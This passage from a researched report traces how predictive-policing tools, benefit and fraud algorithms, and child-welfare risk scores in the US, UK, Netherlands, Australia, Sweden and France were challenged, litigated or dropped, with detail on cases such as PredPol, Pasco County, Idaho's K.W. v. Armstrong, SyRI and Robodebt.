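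The evidence that LASER reduced crime was weak. The consulting firm that helped design it reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That drop was large, but it covered only one Area in one year, and the firm received $413,000 of the grant money. Smith compared 2017 with 2018 and found that violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven Areas and the same or worse in six. The figures for police time were also unreliable. Half of the 138,498 hours the department counted in the zones in 2018 came from parked, empty police cars, and three zones contained police buildings.

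PredPol's numbers had similar faults. For one Area, Palantir's system showed 3,877 hours of patrol in the boxes, while PredPol's own system showed 901. For another, the figures were 9 and 373. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to the boxes, and 74% of them lasted less than a minute. Smith thought that such short visits had a limited effect on residents, but they are also unlikely to have had much effect on theft. He declined to judge whether the software worked. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* appeared the same day.

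### Two endings, two explanations

The police had already stopped using the offender list when the review came out. After the July 2018 meeting they told Areas to stop entering names, and in August they suspended the programme, but the public learned of this only the following spring, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government systems. Chief Michel Moore announced the end of the programme in a memo to the commissioners on 5 April 2019. *LAPD to Dump Program that Uses Data to ID Likely Offenders* (Police Magazine, 2019) described him as bowing to criticism from the audit and from privacy groups. Protesters interrupted the commission's meeting on 9 April several times, according to *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (Audacy, 2019). After the meeting the department also dropped the LASER zones. Its spokesman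 said the data had been inconsistent and the police wanted to reassess them.

This explains why some accounts give 2018 as the year LASER ended and others give 2019. Redden and colleagues also date PredPol in Los Angeles to 2009, but the inspector general, who had the department's records, found that the police first used it in 2011, in the Foothill Area.

PredPol lasted a year longer. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that on 15 October 2019 Moore announced changes to it while rejecting the charge that it unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods. A week later, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition accused the commissioners of legitimising the software, in its *Demand Letter to the LA Police Commission to Annul Oct 15th Vote* (2019). Campaigners also gathered signatures against it from 450 academics that month. On 9 March 2020 they wrote to the commission again because the police were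 still using it. Moore ended its use immediately in a memo dated 15 April.

The memo gave the reason as a financial crisis caused by the pandemic, which prevented the department from signing new contracts. Moore also cited costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that organising had ended it: "This was clearly the community rising up."

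The timing partly supports Moore's explanation, since PredPol survived a year of pressure after the review but was dropped within weeks of the pandemic's start. The inspector general had found in 2019 that the department got the software for free, but Moore could still be right about the cost if that arrangement was about to end, which would fit the memo's reference to new contracts. Even so, a department that has to make cuts will more readily drop a tool if it cannot show the tool's benefit and opponents keep coming to its meetings. The campaign probably put PredPol near the top of the list, and the budget crisis then led the department to drop it. If Moore's explanation is complete, this was not an abandonment in Johnson and colleagues' sense, because harm played no part in the decision.

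The police also never conceded that the programs were biased. They gave up LASER because its data were inconsistent and PredPol because of its cost, which left them free to try again with better data or a cheaper product. The coalition says in *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* that the department announced a successor, a framework for "data-driven" community policing, the month PredPol ended.

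### Did PredPol work, and was it biased?

The best evidence for PredPol comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles Areas and two districts of Kent, in England. Officers patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm on some days and by police crime analysts on others. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, reported that crime was about twice as likely to occur in the algorithm's boxes. Patrols there cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had founded PredPol and so had a financial interest in the result, but random assignment made it harder for that interest to distort the comparison. The trial measured what happened when officers actually patrolled the boxes, whereas years later in Los Angeles, most visits lasted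 under a minute. Kent Police stopped using the software in 2018.

Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted arrests by race in the Los Angeles part of the trial. Police made more arrests in the algorithm's boxes, which the researchers attributed to higher crime there. The share of arrested people who were minorities did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than human planners did. The comparison does not show whether the analysts' choices were fair, and it leaves out stops that did not end in arrest.

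Reporters later found millions of PredPol's predictions, covering 38 American cities and counties, on an unsecured server. Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) analysed 5.9 million of them for The Markup and Gizmodo in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*. In most of these places, the software predicted crime more often on blocks with more Black and Latino residents and more poor households, and some blocks received predictions almost every day. PredPol answered that its software relied on crimes that residents themselves had reported. The reporters also obtained arrest records from some police departments and found no clear sign that arrests rose when PredPol marked an area.

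These findings are compatible. An algorithm that learns from police records can send patrols to much the same neighbourhoods as analysts who read those records, so a trial can show no change even though the burden of policing remains unequal. Whether that counts against PredPol depends on the standard used. The researchers asked whether it was worse than existing practice, while the coalition objected to existing practice as well.

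In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Even a good forecast would have a low hit rate, because each prediction covers a small area during one shift, and crimes such as robbery are rare at that scale. The fairer test is whether the predictions beat an analyst's choices or random ones, which The Markup could not determine from these data. Still, an officer deciding how to spend a shift would want to know that the predicted crime would rarely be reported in the area.

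### Pasco County: a newspaper and a lawsuit

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office began a person-based programme in 2011. Its software produced a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. A separate list covered schoolchildren "at risk" of crime, and a child could be put on it for one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter or having been the victim of a crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*.

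Deputies repeatedly visited the people on the offender list. If a family did not cooperate, deputies wrote citations for long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". One father, Robert Jones, told FOX 13 that deputies came hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son 16 times and him six times (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

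The Tampa Bay Times exposed this in 2020 and counted more than 12,500 checks on listed people, as Brewminate recounts. It also found that property crime in Pasco had fallen about as much as in neighbouring jurisdictions, which undercuts the sheriff's claim that the programme caused the drop. The following March four residents sued with help from the Institute for Justice (2021), a nonprofit law firm. They argued that the visits violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In August a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

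The lawsuit gave them access to evidence that a records request might never have produced. Another group had to go to a Florida appeal court to establish that the office had unlawfully withheld documents about the programme, Southern Legal Counsel reports. The Institute for Justice's lawyers obtained hundreds of hours of body-camera footage and internal emails, according to the institute's *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024). One deputy wrote in an email that the programme was meant to make the people on the list leave or land in prison. A deputy who wrote code citations boasted in his annual review of helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses.

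The sheriff's office resisted for more than three years. In 2022 a spokeswoman said that the programme had reduced crime and that the office would not apologize for it, according to Reason (2024). In 2023 the office told the court that it was phasing the list out, and on 4 December 2024, shortly before the trial, it settled. It admitted violating all three amendments and promised never to resume the programme, and the court kept the power to enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The other families on the list received nothing from the settlement.

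The Pasco plaintiffs won an admission of wrongdoing and a promise that a judge can enforce, neither of which the Los Angeles campaign ever got. They only had to show what deputies did to people whose names the software produced, which they could do with the deputies' own footage, and did not have to prove that the software predicted badly.

### Chicago: an evaluation and a quiet retirement

Chicago's police had a person-based tool with a much longer list, the Strategic Subject List, which they built with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. It estimated people's risk of shooting someone or being shot. The first version, in 2013, named 426 people. Later versions gave a score from 0 to 500 to anyone police had recently arrested and fingerprinted, and the data the city published in 2017 covered almost 400,000 people.

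An early outside evaluation, *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), compared the 426 people on Chicago's Strategic Subject List with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. The police replied, correctly, that they had since replaced that version of the model, but nobody outside the police had evaluated the version in use.

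The police kept the list for another three years, then retired it and a related model on 1 November 2019 without a public announcement. The city's inspector general disclosed this in January 2020. In an advisory, the inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the data, and noted that the scores counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Federal money for the project had also run out. Journalists, civil-liberties lawyers and academics had criticised the list for years, but no single campaign or lawsuit ended it.

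### British police expand their use

Police in Britain have been adding predictive tools. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found through records requests that at least 33 of the 45 territorial and other UK forces Amnesty counted had used some form of crime prediction. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones.

Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the tools learn from records of stop and search and other practices that fall most heavily on Black and poor communities. The National Police Chiefs' Council defended patrols in hot spots as an effective way to deter crime. Good trials, including the one in Pittsburgh, back the council on this, but they are weaker evidence that police need software to choose where to patrol. Amnesty's count groups simple maps of past crime with more elaborate models, so it is better evidence of how common prediction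 is than of how much any force relies on it.

The government went ahead with predictive policing. In August 2025 it put an initial £4 million into a competition to build an interactive map of England and Wales that would combine data from police, councils and social services to show where crime is likely to happen. It aimed to have the map running by 2030. In January 2026, in a white paper on police reform, it promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national centre called Police.AI. The Ministry of Justice has meanwhile worked on a person-based model. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents it had obtained through records requests about a project to predict which people already known to the justice system might kill. The ministry said the work was only for research.

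## How have courts stopped benefit and fraud systems?

The residents who sued the Pasco County sheriff did not have to prove that his software predicted badly, and people who challenge benefit formulas and fraud scores in court have likewise mostly won by arguing that the state gave no proper notice, had no legal power to act as it did, or kept its reasons secret. Plaintiffs in Arkansas, Idaho, the Netherlands and Australia all won on grounds like these between 2016 and 2020, but the results varied widely. Australia gave up its method of calculating debts about a week before it conceded a test case in court. Idaho, by early 2026, still had not replaced a budget formula that a judge ruled unconstitutional in 2016.

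### Arkansas: a formula without an announcement

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home. In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week. On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurse's judgement with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. An assessor still filled in a long questionnaire, but software used some of the answers to sort people into 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours, and nobody at the visit could add more for needs the groups did not capture.

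The Arkansas Department of Human Services made the change because two nurses may give different hours of care to people with the same needs. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool.

The new formula sharply cut many people's care. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. His mother was his paid carer, and the family began to consider a nursing home. Johnson and colleagues describe a recipient who wrote to the state asking it to turn off the algorithm and go back to assessment by people. No official could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

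Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law office, first sued in federal court. Its client Ethel Jacobs was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, and the state had cut her care from 46 hours to 35. In autumn 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) had not adequately told people how its method for setting hours had changed. By then the department had cut hours for 47% of participants, according to Legal Aid's *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). But the ruling was about notice to individuals, so the department could keep the formula if it wrote better letters. Legal Aid recovered about half of the attorney fees it asked for, plus $8,007.30 for the cost of taking testimony, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

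In January 2017 seven people, Ledgerwood among them, sued again, this time in a state court. The department had refused three written offers to meet them first, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017). The plaintiffs now relied on the law that requires an agency to announce a new rule and let the public comment before adopting it. They argued that the department had never properly announced that a formula would replace the nurses. In February Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. The department appealed to the Arkansas Supreme Court and lost in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The average cut of 43% mentioned in that case covers only the seven plaintiffs, not the whole programme.

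The litigation also exposed errors in the software. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. These mistakes were serious, but a vendor could correct them and leave the formula in use.

The ruling on public notice was harder to get around. On 14 May 2018 Griffen ordered the department to stop using the formula because it had not given adequate notice before applying it to about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. But the order lasted only until the department adopted the rule properly, and state law allowed it to adopt some rules on an emergency basis. In Missouri, officials published their home-care formula years before using it, so critics could audit it but lacked this ground for a lawsuit.

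The department then moved to another assessment system, which also used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, says the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care at once, before they could appeal. The lawyers had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal, and they eventually sued again. People who sue a state over Medicaid usually can't recover money for benefits they have already lost, so the new suit targeted individual officials. Three plaintiffs settled in 2023 for $460,000, including their lawyers' fees and costs, and the department agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

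The campaign shut RUGs down about two and a half years after it began. It did not restore the nurses' discretion, and the replacement harmed some people more than the formula they had fought.

### Idaho: a secret spreadsheet

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support at home. An assessor completes two questionnaires about each person and enters the results in a spreadsheet, which calculates the budget. In 2012 people across the state received notices that their budgets had fallen, some by more than 30%. The budget of a 40-year-old man, known in the case as Matthew S., fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor noted that he would lose skills and independence with less help.

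Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, wrote to the Department of Health and Welfare to ask how it had calculated the new budgets, and the department replied that this was a trade secret. Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* that thirteen people then sued in the case that became *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Within weeks, a federal court ordered the department to disclose the system, which turned out to be a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel file.

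The plaintiffs' lawyers had the formulas but still needed someone to explain them. A department employee had devised them, using statistical software to predict each person's future spending from their assessment and past spending. Budgets fell when the department re-ran this model on new data and revised the formulas. The lawyers questioned that employee, the head of the bureau and several supervisors, and each time they asked who could explain a particular cut, the witness named somebody else. Department staff had written the questions in one of the two questionnaires themselves and never tested whether different assessors would answer them the same way.

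The lawyers then hired a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and a specialist in developmental disability. The three experts found that more than two-thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, unbelievable or inconsistent with the department's other systems. The records also underrepresented one of the state's most populous regions.

In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formulas were so unreliable that they deprived people of their budgets arbitrarily. That violated due process, the constitutional right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest an official decision. He also found the letters about budget cuts inadequate, and held that people needed a suitable representative to help them appeal. The department argued that staff could correct a bad budget on review, but staff had no written criteria for doing so. They raised more than 60% of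 the budgets they reviewed, a sign that the formulas worked poorly. The ruling covered a class of about 4,000 people, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016).

That ruling and the settlement after it took lawyers and paralegals more than 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year, and the experts cost over $40,000. The formulas fitted in a spreadsheet, so a campaign against a large machine-learning model could expect to pay more.

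### Ten years of settling

The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to build a new budget tool and aimed to finish it in two years. It missed that target, and it also missed the final deadline of June 2022, which the court set in December 2020.

By then Idaho had chosen a new questionnaire, the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher refused to let people being assessed see the assessors' manual, though it sold the manual on its website for $130. The state argued that circulating the manual freely might spoil the tool and cause the state to lose its contract, and that the budget notices would contain all the information people needed for an appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*). In August 2023 the court held that hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of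 due process" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The publisher would no longer work with Idaho, and the department had to look for another questionnaire.

The department and the court disagree about who is to blame for the delay. The department's paper for legislators, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (Idaho Legislature, 2026), stresses that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns just before the 2022 deadline, and that the court then sent the department "back to square one". In the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Winmill divided the blame. He found the choice of questionnaire reasonable, since a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three candidates and nobody foresaw the trouble over the manual. But federal officials had told the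 department that, as a condition of pandemic funding, it would have to run the old and new tools side by side. The department decided on its own to wait until the condition expired in March 2024, without looking for money to run both or asking the court for more time.

Winmill held the department in contempt, though he called the decision a close call. The penalty was modest, requiring the department to pay the lawyers' fees for monitoring the settlement for one more year. He refused the plaintiffs' request for stronger protections in the meantime because he thought they would slow the work down. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

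A special master, an expert the court appointed in November 2024, took over the search. By September 2025 the state had shortlisted three questionnaires and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* page. The department's January 2026 paper still described it as looking for a new model. That spring the legislature voted to cut payments to the companies that provide the care by $21.8 million for the coming year. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that some lawmakers justified the cut by saying they had approved the money in 2022 partly for a budget tool that never arrived.

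The plaintiffs have still made one solid gain. Until a new tool is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The old formula is still in use, so the case has not strictly shut it down, but the formula can no longer cut anyone's budget below that level. For Matthew S. and the others who sued over sudden cuts, this protection may matter more than what replaces the formula.

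### The Netherlands: a law that nobody could check

When the Dutch case began, none of the plaintiffs could show that the system had harmed them. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a tool for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A 2014 law let groups of public bodies, such as a city, the tax authority and the benefits agency, ask the social affairs ministry to run it on an area. They supplied files covering up to 17 kinds of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, debts and benefits. A government data bureau replaced names with codes, joined the files and compared each person or address with a risk model. It decoded the matches and passed them to the labour inspectorate, which analysed them again and decided whom to report as worth investigating. The ministry kept these reports in a register for up to two years and did not tell the people concerned.

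The ministry used SyRI on neighbourhoods with many poor residents and immigrants in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and Rotterdam. In March 2018 the state was taken to court by a coalition that included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights, Privacy First, a foundation defending patients' privacy and a national council of benefit claimants. Two well-known writers joined as individuals, which helped with publicity. The country's largest trade union, FNV, also joined and held meetings with residents of the Rotterdam neighbourhoods. In 2019 the mayor of Rotterdam stopped the project there. The UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, sent the court a brief supporting the coalition.

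The coalition relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as the country's economic well-being, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The government answered that SyRI only compared data that public bodies already held, that a risk report had no legal effect by itself because an investigator still had to look into it, and that publishing the risk model would teach fraudsters how to avoid it.

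The Hague District Court ruled on the SyRI legislation on 5 February 2020. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. It also held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even without legal consequences. The government's secrecy counted against it on proportionality, because the court could not check what the risk model was, which indicators it used or whether it picked out people because of poverty or migrant background. The law also did not require the state to tell people about a report or give them the means to contest it. The court therefore found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

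The case against SyRI took just under two years. The plaintiffs won without seeing the risk model, having experts analyse it or offering an error rate. Dutch reporters had found in 2019 that the projects had not uncovered any new fraud, which made the system easier to give up, but the judgment would have stood even if SyRI had worked well. The judgment did not affect the separate childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and the state later had to compensate them.

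### Australia: debts by division

Robodebt is the nickname of a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the office wrote to the person instead, often about work from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system divided their yearly income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and used the result to calculate the benefit they should have received each fortnight.

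Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half. She earned nothing while on benefit, reported this to the benefits office, and received about A$528 a fortnight, roughly the 2016 rate for a single person. Under the rules at the time, earnings up to A$104 a fortnight did not reduce the benefit. It fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

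| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$528.00 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$528.00 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$5.40 |

Her yearly income was A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. That income would have reduced her benefit by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the system would calculate a debt of A$6,793.80, and the office could add a 10% recovery fee, even though she owed nothing. The calculation is correct only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits seldom do.

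In the first weeks of 2017, volunteers made the scheme notorious by collecting stories on the website #NotMyDebt from people with false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on the scheme that April, and the department made its letters and website clearer but kept averaging. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided several cases against the department because an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal does not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped only the people in those cases.

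Victoria Legal Aid then looked for a test case that could settle the question for everyone. In early 2019 it sued in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, sued that June after the government took her tax refund to pay a debt she did not owe. The government wiped out this debt too, but the case continued over whether the original decision had been lawful. In November 2019 the department told staff to stop raising debts on averaged income alone. A week later, on 27 November, the government conceded that the decision in Amato's case had been unlawful, because it had no information that could show she had been overpaid in any fortnight.

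Few people in Australia got their money back from the test case. The refunds came from a class action that the firm Gordon Legal filed the same month. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million, and it settled in November, as the trial was due to start. The class had 648,000 members when Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, and The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that 680 of them had objected. Most of the A$1.2 billion in the headline was refunds and cancelled debts. New compensation was about A$112 million, an average of under A$200 per member.

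Murphy thought it should have been obvious to the government that many people on benefits have no steady income. But he was not convinced that ministers or officials knew from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. In July 2023, the report of a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, undermined that view. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but that this advice had not reached the cabinet when it approved the scheme.

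That evidence led to more compensation because, as SBS points out, the first settlement had not taken account of what the commission later uncovered. Gordon Legal appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the total at A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs. The government had changed by then, and in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* the attorney-general, Rowland, called the scheme illegal and immoral and blamed it on the party her own had defeated, which presumably made settling easier.

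The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered to claim by the March deadline, so the average payment would be A$3,800. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that Katherine Prygodicz, one of the lead plaintiffs, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some people went without food because of their debts and that some took their own lives.

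### Two newer contests, in Sweden and France

Fraud scores like SyRI's, which are used to select people for investigation but not to decide their cases, are common in European welfare systems. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of one that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used on claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency had refused to explain the model, but the reporters obtained statistics on about 6,000 people selected for investigation in 2017, which a government inspectorate had collected for its own review. Women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree were more likely than others to be investigated although they had done nothing wrong.

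The agency replied that its system complied with the law and that a person, not the model, decided each case. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the system. Nobody obtained a court judgment, but the agency appears to have taken the model out of use in 2025, during an inquiry by the Swedish data-protection authority. If so, the regulator's inquiry ended the model's use in about a year, whereas the Dutch coalition had needed to go to court. However, the withdrawal sets no legal precedent, and the agency is still free to build another model.

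France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has given recipients a risk score since about 2010. Its software assigns each a number between 0 and 1 every month, and a high number makes a home inspection more likely. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, obtained the code of two older versions through records requests and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood, spending a large part of one's income on rent, and working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults all raised the score. The agency defended the score as a way to find overpayments, many of which are honest mistakes, and withheld the current version to keep people from gaming it.

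This defence has some merit. People with unstable incomes are overpaid more often because they must report each change, so a model that looks for overpayments will find more of them among the poor. That makes the score better at its task, but it also means that the agency's inspectors visit poor families more. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated and breached European data-protection law. By then the agency had replaced its models but was still using a score.

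### Why arguments about procedure worked

A plaintiff trying to prove that a home-care formula gives the wrong hours has to show what the right hours would be. No official record contains that number, and Upturn's comparison of five jurisdictions suggests that officials don't agree on it either. Judges tend to leave such questions to the agency, and if the plaintiff does find a plain error, the agency can correct it and keep using the formula. In Arkansas, a coding mistake in how the formula handled cerebral palsy was left for the vendor to fix, but the court stopped the formula for everyone because the state had not given public notice.

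Claims about procedure need much less evidence. The agency's letters show whether it gave reasons, and its published rules show whether it announced a change. A judge can assess these without a statistician, and a defect in the notice or the legal basis usually affects everyone in the programme. Based on their 43 cases, Pi and colleagues also advise campaigners to frame a challenge around procedural rights, not only as a technical dispute.

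Secrecy can defeat a claim that an algorithm is inaccurate, because the plaintiffs can't test an algorithm they aren't allowed to examine. But secrecy helps to prove a claim that people cannot contest a decision. In the Houston teachers' case, which Eppink quoted to the senators, a federal judge wrote that the proper remedy for secret high-stakes algorithms was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". That remedy would let the vendor keep its formula but stop the public body from using it to make such decisions.

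Challenges to procedure and challenges to accuracy often overlap. In Idaho the plaintiffs won by attacking the accuracy of the formulas as part of a due process claim. They had to show that the results were unreliable enough to be arbitrary, but not what each budget should have been. Even that took three experts and four years. The Robodebt concession was about legal authority and evidence more than procedure, although the averaging error made the lack of evidence easy to see. Stories of suffering, such as Ledgerwood's or those on #NotMyDebt, probably also influenced the systems' owners and judges in ways that do not appear in the legal reasoning. People remember these cases because the plaintiffs won, so they don't show how often procedural claims fail.

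The weakness of a procedural victory is that the owner learns what to do next time. Arkansas could have announced its formula and started again, and it did adopt another formula. The SyRI judgment left room for a law with better safeguards. Disabled people in Nebraska are now suing over a new assessment algorithm that reduces home care, a case described in the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*. Eppink, after more than a decade on the Idaho case, told the senators that long class actions by poor families "are not a viable plan" for governing such systems, and asked Congress for federal rules and enforcement.

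## Why did some risk scores fall while others survived?

The formulas that courts stopped in Arkansas and Australia set people's care hours and debts directly. Most risk scores only advise a person, such as a call screener or a judge, who then decides. When critics attack a score, its owners can say that a person made the decision. Harm is also harder to trace, because nobody outside the office can tell how much the number mattered. Even so, some owners have given up their scores while others have kept very similar ones. Oregon dropped its child-welfare score in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation. Allegheny County still uses its score, although the investigation was mainly about that county and its tool had inspired Oregon's.

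### How the Allegheny score works

The Allegheny tool's developers built it from nearly 77,000 reports of possible neglect from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 recorded facts about the people in each (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The facts came from child-welfare files and from records of jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, and mental-health and addiction services. A statistical method gave each fact a weight and dropped those that added little to the prediction. The first version predicted new reports and children's removal from home. The county later stopped predicting new reports because they may have little to do with serious neglect.

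The software ranks each child by the predicted chance of removal and divides the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means that the predicted chance is as high as in the top 5% of earlier cases. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the civil-liberties group ACLU, notes that the county removed fewer than half of the children with that score.

The household then gets the highest score of any child in it. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Someone reports a worry about the 5-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk family because of the 15-year-old's score. If the household's score is 18 or above and any child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If every child is at least 7 and no score is above 12, the default is to close the report. Supervisors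 can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score affects only reports of neglect and similar problems.

### Oregon gives up its score

Oregon introduced its own version, the Safety at Screening Tool, in 2018. According to the newsletter item *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*, its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of reports, using more than 180 facts. They used only the department's own child-welfare data, leaving out jail, benefits and health records, and added a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. These choices made Oregon's tool milder than Allegheny's by the standards of Allegheny's critics.

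The AP's April 2022 investigation reported Carnegie Mellon University research that found Allegheny's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, then asked his state's Department of Human Services about racial bias in its tool. On 19 May the department emailed its staff that, after "extensive analysis" and to reduce disparities, hotline workers would stop using the score at the end of June (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, AP).

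The department's spokesman said that officials had long been considering a change. He would not describe the disparities or explain why the department had chosen to replace the tool. The email gives harm as a reason, so the decision counts as an abandonment, but the timing is the only evidence that the AP and Wyden caused it. They may only have sped up a plan officials already had.

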